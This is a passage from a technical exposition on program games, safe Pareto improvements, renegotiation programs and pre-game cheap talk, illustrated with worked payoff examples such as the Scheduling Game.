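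We can find player 1's lowest payoff among efficient outcomes by solving a smaller problem that leaves player 1 out. In the game with outcomes A to D, players 2 and 3 get (2,2), (5,2), (2,5) and (4,4). The last three, B, C and D, are efficient for those two players. Player 1's lowest payoff among them is 1, which is the correct minimum. This works in general if we break ties in player 1's favor. If the other players could all agree to move away from player 1's worst efficient outcome, the move would have to hurt player 1, and some efficient outcome would then be even worse for player 1, which is a contradiction. With only one other player, the smaller problem is just to find that player's favorite outcome.

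When a game has few outcomes, a computer can check them all. Auger and colleagues note that finding the efficient options among *N* candidates takes on the order of *N* log *N* steps when there are two or three measures. But the list of outcomes grows quickly. Ten players with ten actions each can produce ten billion combinations, even before they use lotteries.

Better algorithms are still appearing. *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation* reports that earlier exact methods work only on discrete problems, where the options are separate rather than continuous, and that approximate methods fail when the feasible set has a complicated shape. It proposes a more general method, which splits the problem into smaller ones along the boundary of the feasible set. For discrete problems, Zheng and Wang give an exact algorithm that always finishes in *Boundary Decomposition for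 Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization*, though they describe the exact point as challenging to find.

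## Why do programs that read each other's code still make incompatible demands?

Conditional promises are enough to secure mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Scheduling Game they don't settle which slot to choose. Neither player can revise their program by the time the programs read each other, so each has to guess what the other will submit. Even if both guesses are reasonable, the programs can make incompatible demands.

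### When demanding is the best reply to a guess

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct the clash from two kinds of program. A hard program always picks its owner's favorite slot. A yielding program does the same unless the other program is hard, in which case it accepts the other program's slot. Player 2's yielding program, for example, is "slot 1 if the other program is 'always slot 1', otherwise slot 2". This program is attractive because it gets player 2's best slot from anyone who concedes and still gets a meeting against a hard program. Player 1 may therefore think player 2 is quite likely to use it.

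Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will submit the yielding program with probability *q* and the hard program otherwise. Player 1's payoffs are then:

| Player 1's program | Against hard | Against yielding | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: always slot 1 | 0 | 3 | 3*q* |
| Give in: always slot 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yielding: slot 2 if the other is hard, otherwise slot 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − *q* |

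Player 1 expects more from demanding slot 1 than from giving in when 3*q* > 1, or *q* > 1/3. If both players hold such beliefs, their demands clash, even if neither is confident of success. At *q* = 0.4, player 1 thinks a failed meeting is more likely than not, but still expects 1.2 from demanding, compared with 1 from giving in.

The last row shows why a more flexible program doesn't help. Player 1 wants to demand slot 1 from a yielding program and concede to a hard one. But player 2's yielding program gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". A program that contains a concession has a different text, so it can't get a payoff above 1. Even two yielding programs fail to coordinate, because neither contains the unconditional demand that would make the other give way.

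The same calculation works in other games. If a player gets *h* when its demand succeeds, *m* when it gives in, and *d* in conflict, demanding is better when *q* is above (*m* − *d*) / (*h* − *d*). The threshold is 1/4 in Chicken and 1/3 in the Costly War game. If war left each nation with −200 instead of −50, the threshold would rise to 2/3. A worse conflict outcome makes players more cautious, but sufficiently optimistic players still clash and lose more.

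Optimism can also prevent a compromise. A shared coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player an average of 2, but a player who puts *q* above 2/3 expects more than that from demanding. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) make this point about Chicken, where no such agreement appeals to two drivers who each expect the other to swerve. They add that a driver has a reason to claim this expectation even without holding it, because the claim pressures the other to swerve.

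### Why a promise to retreat doesn't solve the problem

In DiGiovanni's example, the players can check each other's commitments only after a delay. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If both do so before either can verify the other's commitment, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down.

Each system could instead promise to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni objects that the other side could exploit this promise by demanding more. If one system settles for whatever is left, the other can demand 90% and get it. If both systems expect this, each has a reason to keep its own demand unconditional.

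### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on what each should demand may still agree to make a clash less damaging. Suppose two nations would fight over a territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their delegates could instead accept a lottery that awards the territory to each side with the probability that it would have won the war. If the nations in the Costly War game are evenly matched, each gets an average payoff of 50 from the lottery instead of −50 from war. The whole gain comes from avoiding the war's damage. Neither nation has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

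This is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea. Its main example, the Demand Game, again involves Aliceland and Bobbesia, which now both want an oil-rich desert. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country raises an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both raise one. If both also demand the desert, they fight and each gets −3.

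The parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions. They trust the commissions' judgment but can't put probabilities on what they will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both parliaments forbid armies and tell the commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The countries' real payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are then:

| What the commissions choose | Default, with armies | New instructions, without armies |
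|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions still act as if each country loses 3 in a clash, so they base their choices on the same payoffs as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions will therefore make the same choices, and that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. Under these assumptions, the new instructions improve the outcome when both commissions demand the desert and change nothing otherwise.

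Without the pretend penalty, the change wouldn't be safe. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoffs, demanding the desert gets an unarmed country 1 instead of 0 if the other country also demands it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other refrains. Both commissions would therefore demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 by default would be worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a new game an SPI on the original if every player is certain to get at least as much from it, and a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of getting more. The parliaments can check this without predicting what the commissions will do. They need only assume that the commissions would make corresponding choices in the two games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who must decide which of two games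 other people will play.

Neither parliament wants to disarm alone, so each makes its instructions conditional. Each program uses the new instructions if the other program is identical, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs of this kind can implement any SPI as a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least its security level. The proof uses Tennenholtz's method of comparing texts.

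An SPI does not have to remove all conflict. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that dispute a newly navigable seaway. By default, each country asserts its claim by either sending its navy or making an announcement. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, they get payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, each gets −10.

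The countries can instead write their choices on paper, reveal them together, and carry out the lottery they fixed in advance for that pair of choices. The lotteries turn a payoff of *v* into an average of 0.6*v* + 2. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, and −10 becomes −4. (The paper lists −5.5 for the last case, but the formula and an even lottery between two navies and two announcements both give −4.) The countries may still go to war, but no pair of choices leaves either worse off than it would in the original game. They can also play the new game themselves, without delegates who follow altered payoffs.

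The same paper considers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. If they can also commit to an outcome that depends on those defaults, they have an SPI whenever an inefficient outcome remains after they rule out dominated actions. Readable programs suit this well because a program can contain its owner's default as a separate piece of code.

### How a renegotiation program works

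DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI for program games as a rule that changes each player's program. The rule must leave both players at least as well off for every pair of original programs and make someone better off for at least one pair. Oesterheld objects that although an SPI guarantees more than one default way of playing, some third option might be better still, so it isn't obvious why players should choose the SPI. DiGiovanni presents the broad definition as a possible answer, because a rule that covers every pair of programs doesn't depend on singling out one default.

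The rule that they propose puts each player's original program inside a renegotiation program. The original becomes the default program. The player adds a renegotiation function, which assigns to every outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players. An efficient outcome therefore keeps its payoffs. The renegotiation program then runs as follows:

- **Line 1** checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
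- **Line 2** works out the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do against each other.
- **Line 3** checks whether the two renegotiation functions assign the same replacement to that outcome.
- **Line 4** plays its owner's part in the replacement if they do.
- **Lines 5 and 6** play its owner's part in the default outcome if they don't.
- **Lines 7 and 8** run the default program against the other program if that program doesn't renegotiate.

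Line 2 runs only the default programs, which aren't renegotiation programs, so the two renegotiation programs don't call each other forever. Line 3 compares the replacements for only one outcome, so the functions can differ for other outcomes.

Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game have hard programs as their defaults, and both renegotiation functions replace every failed meeting with slot 3. Line 2 computes the default outcome, in which player 1 picks slot 1 and player 2 picks slot 2. Line 3 checks that both functions replace this outcome with slot 3, and line 4 picks that slot, so each player gets 1 instead of 0. If player 2's default had been to give in, the players would have met at slot 1, and renegotiation would have left player 1's payoff at 3. If player 2 had submitted a hard program without renegotiation, player 1's program would have run its hard default and both players would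 have got 0.

Renegotiation can replace one conflict with another that is much less destructive. In an example from DiGiovanni, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under their renegotiation programs, both agents keep their demands, but each side tries to take over without using a doomsday device.

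### When players want to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that renegotiation is an SPI if both players use the same renegotiation function. Then the checks in lines 1 and 3 always succeed, so the players always get the replacement for their default outcome. By definition, that replacement is at least as good for both players, and for some outcomes it is better for at least one of them.

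This doesn't show that a player would choose to renegotiate. A player may worry that willingness to accept an improvement will weaken its bargaining position. Proposition 2 addresses this worry. If some players in a subjective equilibrium don't use renegotiation programs, they can all put their programs inside renegotiation programs and the result is still a subjective equilibrium, provided that the players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation.

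The proof compares the old and new programs against every program the other player might submit. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the new program runs the old one as its default and gets the same payoff. If the other program does renegotiate but proposes a different replacement, both programs run their defaults and the payoff is again the same. If the replacements match, the player does at least as well as before. The new program is therefore never worse, but it may be no better. So DiGiovanni and colleagues add that players choose to renegotiate when their expected payoffs are equal, because they like having more opportunities to coordinate.

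The first two cases depend heavily on the no-punishment assumption. Under this assumption, when two programs fail to renegotiate, each responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this as plausible because players have little reason to punish a program that treats them no differently.

But the yielding program in the paper's example breaks the assumption if it compares texts literally. If player 1 puts "always slot 1" inside a renegotiation program, player 2's yielding program no longer finds the exact text that makes it give way, so it picks slot 2. Player 1 then gets 0 instead of 3, even though player 2 didn't want to punish anyone. The assumption would hold if the yielding program looked for the default inside the renegotiation program. Proposition 2 therefore depends on the players' motives and on how they expect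 each other's programs to read code.

### The SPI selection problem

Players have a reason to use some renegotiation function (Proposition 2), but the proposition doesn't specify which one. After a failed meeting in the Scheduling Game, player 1 may propose slot 1 while player 2 proposes slot 2. Both proposals improve on (0,0), but they fail the check in line 3 that they match, so the programs return to their defaults and nobody meets. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of choosing among improvements the SPI selection problem.

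Every feasible outcome in this game is at least as good for both players as (0,0), so when they choose a replacement for a failed meeting, they are choosing from the whole feasible set again. Optimistic players can still fail to agree on slot 3, even if it looks like a natural compromise. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will propose slot 3 with probability 0.7 and slot 1 with probability 0.3. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.7 from proposing slot 3 and 0.9 from proposing slot 1. If player 2 has the mirror-image beliefs, each proposes its own favorite and both get 0.

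The Demand Game avoids the problem because it has only one SPI that changes anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a small change to the game would create a second. Suppose the countries had another unarmed option that let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both chose it. Aliceland would then prefer the new SPI, and Bobbesia would not. Players may also be unable to tell which SPI they prefer. If one mostly improves the war outcome and another mostly improves the other outcomes, the choice depends on how likely war is, and the players may have no probability for that.

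Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often such disagreements arise in random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and estimated each SPI's value by assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely. When delegates followed altered payoffs, as in the Demand Game, both players could gain in about 6% of games, and their favorite SPIs differed in only 3% of those. With lotteries like those in the seaway dispute, both could gain in 8% of games, and their favorites differed in 39% of those. When the players could also pay each other, both could gain in 13% of games, and their favorites differed in 63% of those.

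In the experiments, more flexible methods produced more improvements and more disagreement about them. The experiments didn't include renegotiation programs, which are more flexible than altered payoffs because they can replace each outcome separately. Results from random games also provide little evidence of how often disagreements arise in real disputes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can benefit without solving the selection problem by accepting whatever SPI the other player demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In the Scheduling Game, a player who accepted either efficient slot after a clash would get at least 1. But that player could no longer insist on its favorite slot, and if both players did this, neither would name an improvement. In an earlier draft of their paper, they acknowledge that the instructions would need a rule for this case, but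 treat it as a lesser problem. In a symmetric game, the players might also settle on a symmetric SPI because it stands out. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead relax the exact match in line 3 by letting each program name a set of acceptable improvements.

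## Does talking before the game secure each player the same minimum?

Players who disagree about which safe improvement to adopt are in much the same position as people who argue for different plans before a game. The Pareto meet comes from Rabin's study of these pre-game discussions, published as a Berkeley working paper in 1991 and in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1994.

Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. The messages don't directly affect payoffs, nobody can verify them, and they don't bind the sender. A common hypothesis was that talk leads players to a Nash equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is efficient. Rabin rejected the strong form of both claims, but proved that in equilibrium, players who talk for long enough each get at least a certain minimum payoff.

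### Which statements deserve belief

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for whether to believe a player's statement about what it will do. A statement is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, but not when it is false.

In the Scheduling Game, player 1's statement "I'll pick slot 1" passes both tests. If player 2 believes it, player 2 will pick slot 1 too, so player 1's best choice is slot 1. If player 1 really planned to pick slot 2, the lie would hurt player 1, because the two would pick different slots.

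A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both. Player 1 wants player 2 to cooperate whatever player 1 plans to do, and would do better by defecting even if player 2 believed the promise. Talk can therefore support only the Nash equilibria of the base game, which are the agreements each player wants to keep when it expects the other to keep them.

### How much extra rounds of talk help

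*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a 1987 model by the economist Joseph Farrell, which Rabin built on. Farrell studied the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the Scheduling Game without slot 3. In each round, both players announce at the same time what they intend to do. They ignore the announcements until a pair forms an equilibrium, which they treat as an agreement and carry out. If the talk ends without an agreement, they play the equilibrium in which both randomize in the same way.

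With the Scheduling Game's payoffs, this fallback gives each player an average of only 3/4. Even the other player's favorite slot would pay 1.

With one round of talk before the game, each player in the symmetric equilibrium insists on its own favorite slot with probability 0.9 and offers the other's favorite with probability 0.1. A player who insists gets 3 if the other gives in and otherwise gets the fallback payoff of 3/4, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.975. A player who gives in gets 1 if the other insists and 3/4 if both give in, which also averages 0.975. Neither choice is better, so both players are willing to randomize.

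With two rounds, the same calculation applies to the first round, except that if it fails, each player is left with 0.975 instead of 0.75.

| Rounds of talk | Chance that a player insists in the first round | Average payoff for each player | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| One | 90% | 0.975 | 48.75% |
| Two | 98.8% | 0.9997 | 49.98% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 1 | approaches 50% |

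Each extra round makes failure in the current round less harmful, so the players insist more often at the start. Their average payoff approaches 1 as rounds are added, well short of the 2 from a shared coin toss. Crawford likewise notes that unlimited talk doesn't make the outcome of Farrell's model fully efficient.

The limit of 1 is each player's payoff at the other's favorite slot. It is also each player's Pareto meet minimum, so in this game long talk secures only that minimum.

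### Rabin's theorem

Rabin extended the analysis to every two-player game of complete information, in which both players know all the actions and payoffs. The players again make simultaneous announcements over many rounds, and they can voluntarily agree to play any Nash equilibrium of the base game. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* later narrowed this choice to equilibria that stand out.

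The theorem assumes that the players' behavior in the whole process, including the talk, is in equilibrium. If they talk for long enough, each gets at least its payoff in its worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium.

Here, an equilibrium's efficiency is judged only against other equilibria. Farrell and Rabin use the same standard when they discuss the claim that talk leads to efficient equilibria. They restate Rabin's minimum as the payoff a player would get in the other player's favorite Nash equilibrium. The two descriptions agree because the efficient equilibrium that is worst for one player is the best for the other.

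Farrell and Rabin explain the result by noting that the worst a player can do is give up and tell the other, "You choose." Giving up in a two-sided negotiation puts a player in the position of the listener in another of Farrell's models, which Crawford also describes. In that model, only one player speaks, and it suggests what both should do. If some equilibrium gives the speaker the highest payoff it could reasonably hope for, the speaker gets that payoff. In the Scheduling Game, a lone speaker would name its favorite slot and get 3, and the listener would go along and get 1.

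The talk has to be long because two players may give in at the same moment and need more rounds to try again. In the one-round version above, a player who gives in gets 1 only nine times in ten. The rest of the time, the other player gives in too, their announcements don't match, and they have no round left to fix this, so the average is 0.975 instead of 1.

### What the theorem assumes about language

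The theorem also assumes that the players take each other's words seriously. Every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, in which the players send meaningless messages and ignore what they hear. In that equilibrium, talking secures them no more than they would have got without it. Farrell and Rabin consider such behavior absurd between people who share a language, and state the minimum only for "plausible" equilibria.

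The effect of talking before the game is disputed in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each get 9 if both hunt a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits together are both equilibria, but only the first is efficient. Rabin's minimum is therefore 9 for each hunter, and securing it would prevent any loss from poor coordination.

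Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk would achieve nothing here. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits still wants the other to believe "I'll hunt stag", because if the other goes after the stag, more rabbits are left and the speaker's payoff rises from 7 to 8. The statement is self-committing but not self-signaling, so Aumann thought the listener should disregard it. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument is strong but suspect that talk would still make the stag hunt much more likely. If Aumann is right, players can't count on Rabin's minimum in this game, even though their interests barely conflict.

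Other conventions would give the players more than the minimum. Farrell and Rabin describe one in which both players say "odd" or "even" at the same time. If the words match, they go to one player's favorite, and otherwise to the other's. A player who picks a word at random makes both results equally likely, so in the Scheduling Game each player would average 2. Farrell and Rabin nevertheless expect people to argue for their own favorites. The theorem's minimum doesn't depend on the players adopting such a convention.

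### When the players may be wrong about each other

Rabin defined two solution concepts, which are rules for predicting players' behavior. In a negotiated equilibrium, as DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, each player knows the other's strategy exactly, apart from the results of any randomizing. Under negotiated rationalizability, each player still maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs, but those beliefs about what the other player will do can be wrong. Of the two concepts, only negotiated equilibrium guarantees each player the minimum.

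Talking before the game fails to secure each player the same minimum for the same reason that flat demands clash in a program game. Suppose each player in the Scheduling Game thinks the other has an even chance of giving in during the last round of talk and, if the other doesn't, an even chance of backing down when they choose their slots. Each expects at least 1.5 from holding out, so neither concedes and both get 0.

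These beliefs are wrong, but each player has some reason to expect a late concession, because a player who was sure that the other would never yield would sensibly give in at the last moment. More rounds don't help, because neither player expected the other to yield early, so neither learns anything from the early refusals. In a negotiated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who faced certain refusal would know it and accept the other's slot.

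Crawford writes that Rabin used negotiated rationalizability to derive useful bounds on players' expected payoffs when they can talk without limit. Costa-Gomes (2002), in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, also describes lower bounds derived without assuming equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues, however, report that players aren't guaranteed the minimum. These statements are compatible if the bounds apply to what each player expects given its own beliefs. A player who can get 1 by giving up will hold out only if it expects holding out to yield at least 1. In the example, both players expect 1.5 or more, but both get 0.

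Even in a negotiated equilibrium, the minimum applies only to a player's average payoff, so a player with correct beliefs about the odds can still get less in a single play. In Farrell's model with the Scheduling Game's payoffs, the players fail to meet at least half the time, and both get 0 when they do.

Experiments give some support to the general picture. Farrell and Rabin cite work by Russell Cooper and colleagues, who found that talk improved coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and that several rounds of talk helped more than one. In a somewhat similar game, two-way talk seemed much less effective than one-way talk, which fits the idea that players will argue when both can speak. Costa-Gomes adapted Rabin's model to analyze the Battle of the Sexes results and earlier experiments in which people bargained more freely.

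### When players take turns

People usually take turns in conversation rather than speaking simultaneously. Santos (1991), in *Cheap-talk pregame communication*, extended Farrell's framework to symmetric games with any finite number of actions and also studied players speaking in sequence. Santos studied sequential announcements again in *Alternating-Announcements Cheap Talk* (2000). DiGiovanni and colleagues report that the results for alternating announcements are analogous to Rabin's.

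A short version of the Scheduling Game shows why the order of speaking need not change the minimum. Suppose player 1 proposes a slot, player 2 accepts or refuses, and the talk ends. If both expect a refusal to lead to the randomizing equilibrium, player 2 accepts slot 1, because accepting gives it 1 and refusing gives it 3/4. Player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets exactly its minimum. A single exchange is enough because only one player speaks at a time, so they can't both concede at once.

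Taking turns doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, however. Player 2 may still refuse slot 1, hoping that player 1 will switch to slot 2, while player 1 stays with slot 1, hoping that player 2 will accept it.

### What changes when the promises are code

Programs can enforce agreements that talk can't. In the following game, talk secures player 2 less than the PMM:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
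|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1: down** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

The two outcomes in the top row are efficient, so the PMM is (1,1). But neither is a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 would switch to right from (3,1) and player 1 would switch to down from (1,3). In the only equilibrium, player 1 goes up half the time and player 2 goes left a quarter of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.5 and 0.5.

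Rabin's minimum for player 2 is therefore 0.5. Player 2 can't improve on this by proposing player 1's favorite outcome, because player 1 has no reason to believe that player 2 will play left. In the program game, the players could submit matching programs that play up and left and punish a player who submits any other text. Player 2 would then get 1, its PMM payoff.

In *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025), players propose actions in rounds, and the agreement binds them once they confirm each other's proposals. They can still end up with an inefficient agreement.

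A player who writes a program must also write any concession in advance, whereas a player in a conversation can insist for many rounds and concede only at the end. The other program can read the concession and hold firm because of it, as the yielding program in the Scheduling Game does. A player who tells the other "You choose" may therefore lose the chance of a better outcome, even against an opponent who would have yielded.

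The main obstacle is still what players believe about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that subjective equilibrium is closer to negotiated rationalizability, under which talk guarantees nothing, than to negotiated equilibrium. They therefore ask whether binding, conditional commitments can secure the minimum even when players have mistaken beliefs about each other.

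## How can programs guarantee each player the least-preferred efficient payoff?

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can guarantee each player at least their least-preferred efficient payoff, even when players are wrong about each other, as long as their beliefs meet certain conditions. The method changes only what happens when the players' demands conflict, not the demands themselves.

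Macé and colleagues introduce the idea with the Costly War game. Suppose each of the two nations bargains as it would have anyway, but also names an outcome to replace war if they fail to agree. The replacement takes effect only if both nations name the same one. It makes no difference if bargaining succeeds and leaves both nations better off if bargaining fails. So neither nation loses by naming a replacement that gives each side at most 0, the payoff from giving up the whole territory. The best replacement of this kind is the PMM, (0,0).

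This sketch leaves two problems. The nations might name different replacements. They have also agreed in advance to play by the new rules, whereas in a program game each player has to want to change its own program.

### Accepting more than one improvement

Each renegotiation program described so far proposes a single replacement for the default outcome, and renegotiation fails unless the proposals match. In the earlier example, player 1 believed that player 2 would propose slot 3 with probability 0.7 and slot 1 otherwise, so player 1's expected payoff was at most 0.9.

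If player 1's program could accept either slot, player 1 would expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. Suppose player 2 has the mirror-image beliefs and accepts slots 2 and 3. Both programs then accept slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program declare a renegotiation set, which contains all the improvements it is willing to accept. The outcomes in both players' sets form the agreement set. If the agreement set is empty, the programs play their defaults.

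With shared lotteries, a renegotiation set can cover a whole region of the feasible triangle. In an example from the paper, the defaults lead to (0,0). Player 1 thinks that player 2 will probably accept only (1,3) among the efficient outcomes, but might also accept (3,1). Player 1 can respond with a set that contains (3,1) and every outcome that is no better than (3,1) for either player. In this game, those are all the outcomes that give player 2 at most 1.

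If player 2's set mirrors player 1's and contains every outcome that pays player 1 at most 1, the best outcome the sets share is (1,1). If player 2's set also includes (3,1), player 1 gets 3, because (3,1) is at least as good for both players as anything else in player 1's set. Unlike the compliant player that Oesterheld and Conitzer described, player 1 has a fallback and can still get its favorite outcome.

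### Making the set depend on the other program

Adding a fallback to a fixed set can cost a player a better deal. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes that pay player 2 at most 0.8, and wonders whether to add (1,1). Player 1 considers two programs that player 2 might submit:

- **A program that accepts only (1,1) and (1,3).** Without the addition, the sets don't overlap and each player gets 0. With it, each gets 1.
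- **A program that accepts only (1,1) and (2,0.8).** Without the addition, the players agree on (2,0.8). With it, the agreement set contains both outcomes, and neither is better for both players. If the programs settle on (1,1), player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

(The payoffs (2,0.8) come from a lottery that picks slot 1 with probability 0.65, slot 2 with probability 0.05 and no meeting otherwise.)

If player 1 thinks the second program is much more likely, it will leave out (1,1) and risk getting nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that a fixed set can't always include the minimum without lowering the player's expected payoff.

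The proposed solution is to let the set depend on the other program. Each program contains a renegotiation function that takes the other player's renegotiation function and the default outcome *a*, and returns a set of outcomes. Player 1's set is RN₁(RN₂, *a*). Every outcome in the set must be at least as good as *a* for both players. Player 1 can now include (1,1) in the set when facing the program that would otherwise refuse any deal, and exclude it when facing the program that would accept (2,0.8).

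### Choosing from the agreement set

The agreement set may contain many outcomes, so the programs need a shared rule for picking one. This rule, the selection function sel, must pick an outcome that is efficient among those in the agreement set.

The selection function must also be transitive. It picks sel(*S*) from the agreement set *S*. If we add to *S* only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as sel(*S*), the function's new choice must also be at least as good for both as sel(*S*).

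If the selection function isn't transitive, a player could lose by accepting an improvement. Suppose the agreement set contains (2,0.8) and (0.8,2), and the function picks (0.8,2). Player 2 then agrees to add (1,2), which is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. A function that isn't transitive could then pick (2,0.8), and player 2's payoff would drop from 2 to 0.8. A transitive function has to pick (1,2). One simple transitive rule picks the outcome with the highest total payoff and breaks ties in favor of player 1.

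Player 2 would prefer a rule that breaks ties the other way, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players can offset any bias in the selection function by changing their renegotiation sets. Suppose one function always picks player 1's favorite outcome from the agreement set, and another always picks player 2's. If both players narrow their sets to the single outcome that the second function would have picked, the first function has to pick it too. Players can therefore reach the same outcomes under either function.

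The paper's appendix describes how players might settle on a function. Each player submits a program for every possible selection function, and all of that player's programs share the same default program. One player names a function, and the others then take turns reporting their choices. If all the choices match, the players' programs for that function run; otherwise, their defaults run. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it reasonable for players to expect the same distribution of outcomes under every function, in which case nobody has a reason to refuse the one named. The players still have to pick the same function, but they face a similar task when they choose a programming language, where agreeing matters more than which language they use.

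The proof shows only that the same outcomes remain reachable. It is a further assumption that players will expect the same outcomes. If player 1 thought player 2 would submit the same sets under every selection function, player 1 would still want the function that favors player 1.

### The Pareto meet projection

The programs can now coordinate on an improvement, but the players still need a reason to accept improvements large enough to give each of them their least-preferred efficient payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues identify a set of outcomes that a player can accept without weakening its position, called the player's Pareto meet projection (PMP).

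Let *a* be an outcome with payoffs (*a*₁, *a*₂), and let (*m*₁, *m*₂) be the PMM. Player 1's projection of *a*, written PMP₁(*a*), contains every feasible outcome with payoffs (*x*₁, *x*₂) such that

*x*₁ ≥ max{*m*₁, *a*₁} and *x*₂ = max{*m*₂, *a*₂}.

Player 2's projection reverses the roles:

*x*₁ = max{*m*₁, *a*₁} and *x*₂ ≥ max{*m*₂, *a*₂}.

In player 1's projection, player 2 gets exactly the larger of its minimum and its payoff in *a*. Player 1 gets at least the larger of its own minimum and its own payoff in *a*, and possibly much more.

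In the Scheduling Game, the PMM is (1,1). If the players fail to meet, *a* is (0,0). Player 1's projection then contains the outcomes that pay player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. On a graph with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis, these outcomes form a horizontal line from (1,1) to (3,1). Player 2's projection is a vertical line from (1,1) to (1,3). The lines intersect at (1,1), which the players can reach by meeting at slot 3.

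At the payoffs (0.8, 2), only player 1 is below its minimum. Both players' projections raise player 1's payoff to at least 1, and player 1's projection keeps player 2's payoff at 2.

| Starting outcome | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) to (3,1) | (1,1) to (1,3) | (1,1) |
| (0.8,2) | (1,2) to (2,2) | (1,2) to (1,3) | (1,2) |
| (1.5,1.5) | (1.5,1.5) to (2.5,1.5) | (1.5,1.5) to (1.5,2.5) | (1.5,1.5) |

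The crossing point always has payoffs (max{*m*₁, *a*₁}, max{*m*₂, *a*₂}). It raises any player's payoff that is below their minimum to that minimum and leaves other payoffs unchanged. In the last row, both players are already above their minimums, so the crossing point is the starting outcome. With two players and shared lotteries, the crossing point is always feasible.

### The full program

DiGiovanni and colleagues call their method conditional set-valued renegotiation and set it out as Algorithm 2. Player 1's version runs as follows:

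- **Lines 1 and 2** check that player 2's program is also of this type and work out the default outcome, as in the earlier renegotiation programs.
- **Line 3** finds both players' renegotiation sets for that outcome and takes their overlap, the agreement set.
- **Line 4** checks whether the agreement set contains anything.
- **Line 5** replaces the default outcome with the selection function's choice if it does.
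- **Line 6** plays player 1's part in the resulting outcome, which is still the default if the sets didn't overlap.
- **Lines 7 and 8** run player 1's default program against player 2's program if that program isn't of this type.

Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game have hard default programs, which always pick their owners' favorite slots. Each player accepts any improvement that gives the other a payoff of at most 1. Line 2 finds that the players would miss each other. Line 3 finds the outcomes that give each player at most 1, line 5 picks (1,1), and line 6 plays slot 3.

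These players happened to choose sets that reach the minimum. To show that players have a reason to do so, DiGiovanni and colleagues modify an arbitrary program of this type. The modified program, called the PMP-extension, keeps the old default and adds to the old renegotiation set its owner's projection of the outcome that the old program would have reached against the same opponent.

The outcome the old program reaches may differ from the default outcome, because the old program may already be able to renegotiate. For example, player 1's earlier program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.8. If player 2 accepts (1,1) and (2,0.8), the old program reaches (2,0.8), so the extension adds the outcomes from (2,1) to (3,1). If the extension had used the default outcome, (0,0), it would have added (1,1) and again risked losing the better deal.

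The extended program has to read player 2's program to work out which outcome the old program would have reached. It could not do this if renegotiation sets were fixed.

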